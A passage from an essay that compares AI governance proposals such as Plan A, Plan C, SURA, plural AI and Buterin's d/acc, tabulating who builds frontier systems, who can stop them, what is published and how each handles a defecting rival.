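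Buterin should like that, under Plan A, many companies reach the frontier, nobody gets a decisive lead, and outsiders can read the research. But two governments control the chips and decide who gets a license, and Alexander describes the other chipmaking countries as client states on very short leashes. For most of the world, that is still government by distant powers. The *AI 2040* summary also promises public research, which helps companies that have the chips to train their own models, but not public weights, which would help people who could never afford to train one.

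### What each proposal leaves open

| Proposal | Who builds | Who can stop it | What they publish | If a rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Dozens of companies in several countries | The US and China, through chips and inspections | AI research | Inspectors look for hidden chips, and each side can threaten the other's computers |
| Plan C | The careful companies in the lead | Those companies, perhaps under pressure from staff | Nothing in particular before the final release | The lead shrinks and they release sooner |
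| SURA | Nobody who accepts it | Each company, employee or country for itself | Their reasons for stopping | No plan in Alexander's definition; in Irving's version, training resumes |
| Naam's plural AI | Many competing companies, closed and open | No single body | Some model weights | Other developers' AIs help to expose it |
| Transparent sandbox | Not specified | Probably any jurisdiction holding part of the weights | Not the weights | It has no hold on models trained elsewhere |
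| d/acc | Not specified | International bodies, but only by stopping everyone | Defensive technology; no rule for frontier weights | Defenses have to hold |

D/acc is least specific about who should build the most powerful systems. Buterin wants other developers to stay close to the leader, but doesn't say which ones, who would license them or how they would get enough chips. He also gives no rule for deciding whether to release a frontier model. His sympathy for open-weight laboratories is in tension with his wish for strict regulation of the largest models.

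His proposals only partly address how to stop a reckless company. His compute pause can't single out one company, and liability would make the reckless company pay only after the harm is done.

D/acc deals with defection by relying on defenses that work no matter who breaks the rules. This is an advantage over Plan A, which depends on Washington and Beijing keeping an agreement for 11 years, and over Plan C, which depends on the right companies being ahead. But defection is also where overestimating the defenses would do the most damage, because d/acc names nobody who could stop a laboratory that the defenses failed to contain.
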